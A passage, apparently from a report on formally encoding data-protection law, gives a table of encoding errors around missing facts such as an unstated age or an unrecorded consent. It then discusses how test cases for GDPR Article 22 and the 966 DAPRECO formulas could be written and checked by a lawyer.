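| A user of unknown age counts as old enough | A user who never gave an age | Unlikely, since "unless the user is under 16" sounds right | Only if the other team treats missing facts differently |
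| A claimed consent that nobody gave needs no proof | A company with no record of any consent | Possible, with a careful reader | Likely, if the other team starts from the company's claim |
| No right exists before an identity check | A request from someone not yet identified | Likely, since the extra condition is visible | Likely |

The test cases look best in this table partly because each one was written after somebody had found the error. Before an error is found, an encoder has to guess which cases matter. A solver can help by generating a case for every rule and exception, including cases where a fact is missing, and a lawyer can then supply the expected answers. Article 22 might need a few dozen cases, which a lawyer could work through in a day or two. Covering all 966 formulas in DAPRECO would be a long project, and the lawyer would have to revisit the answers whenever a court or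 a legislature changed the law.
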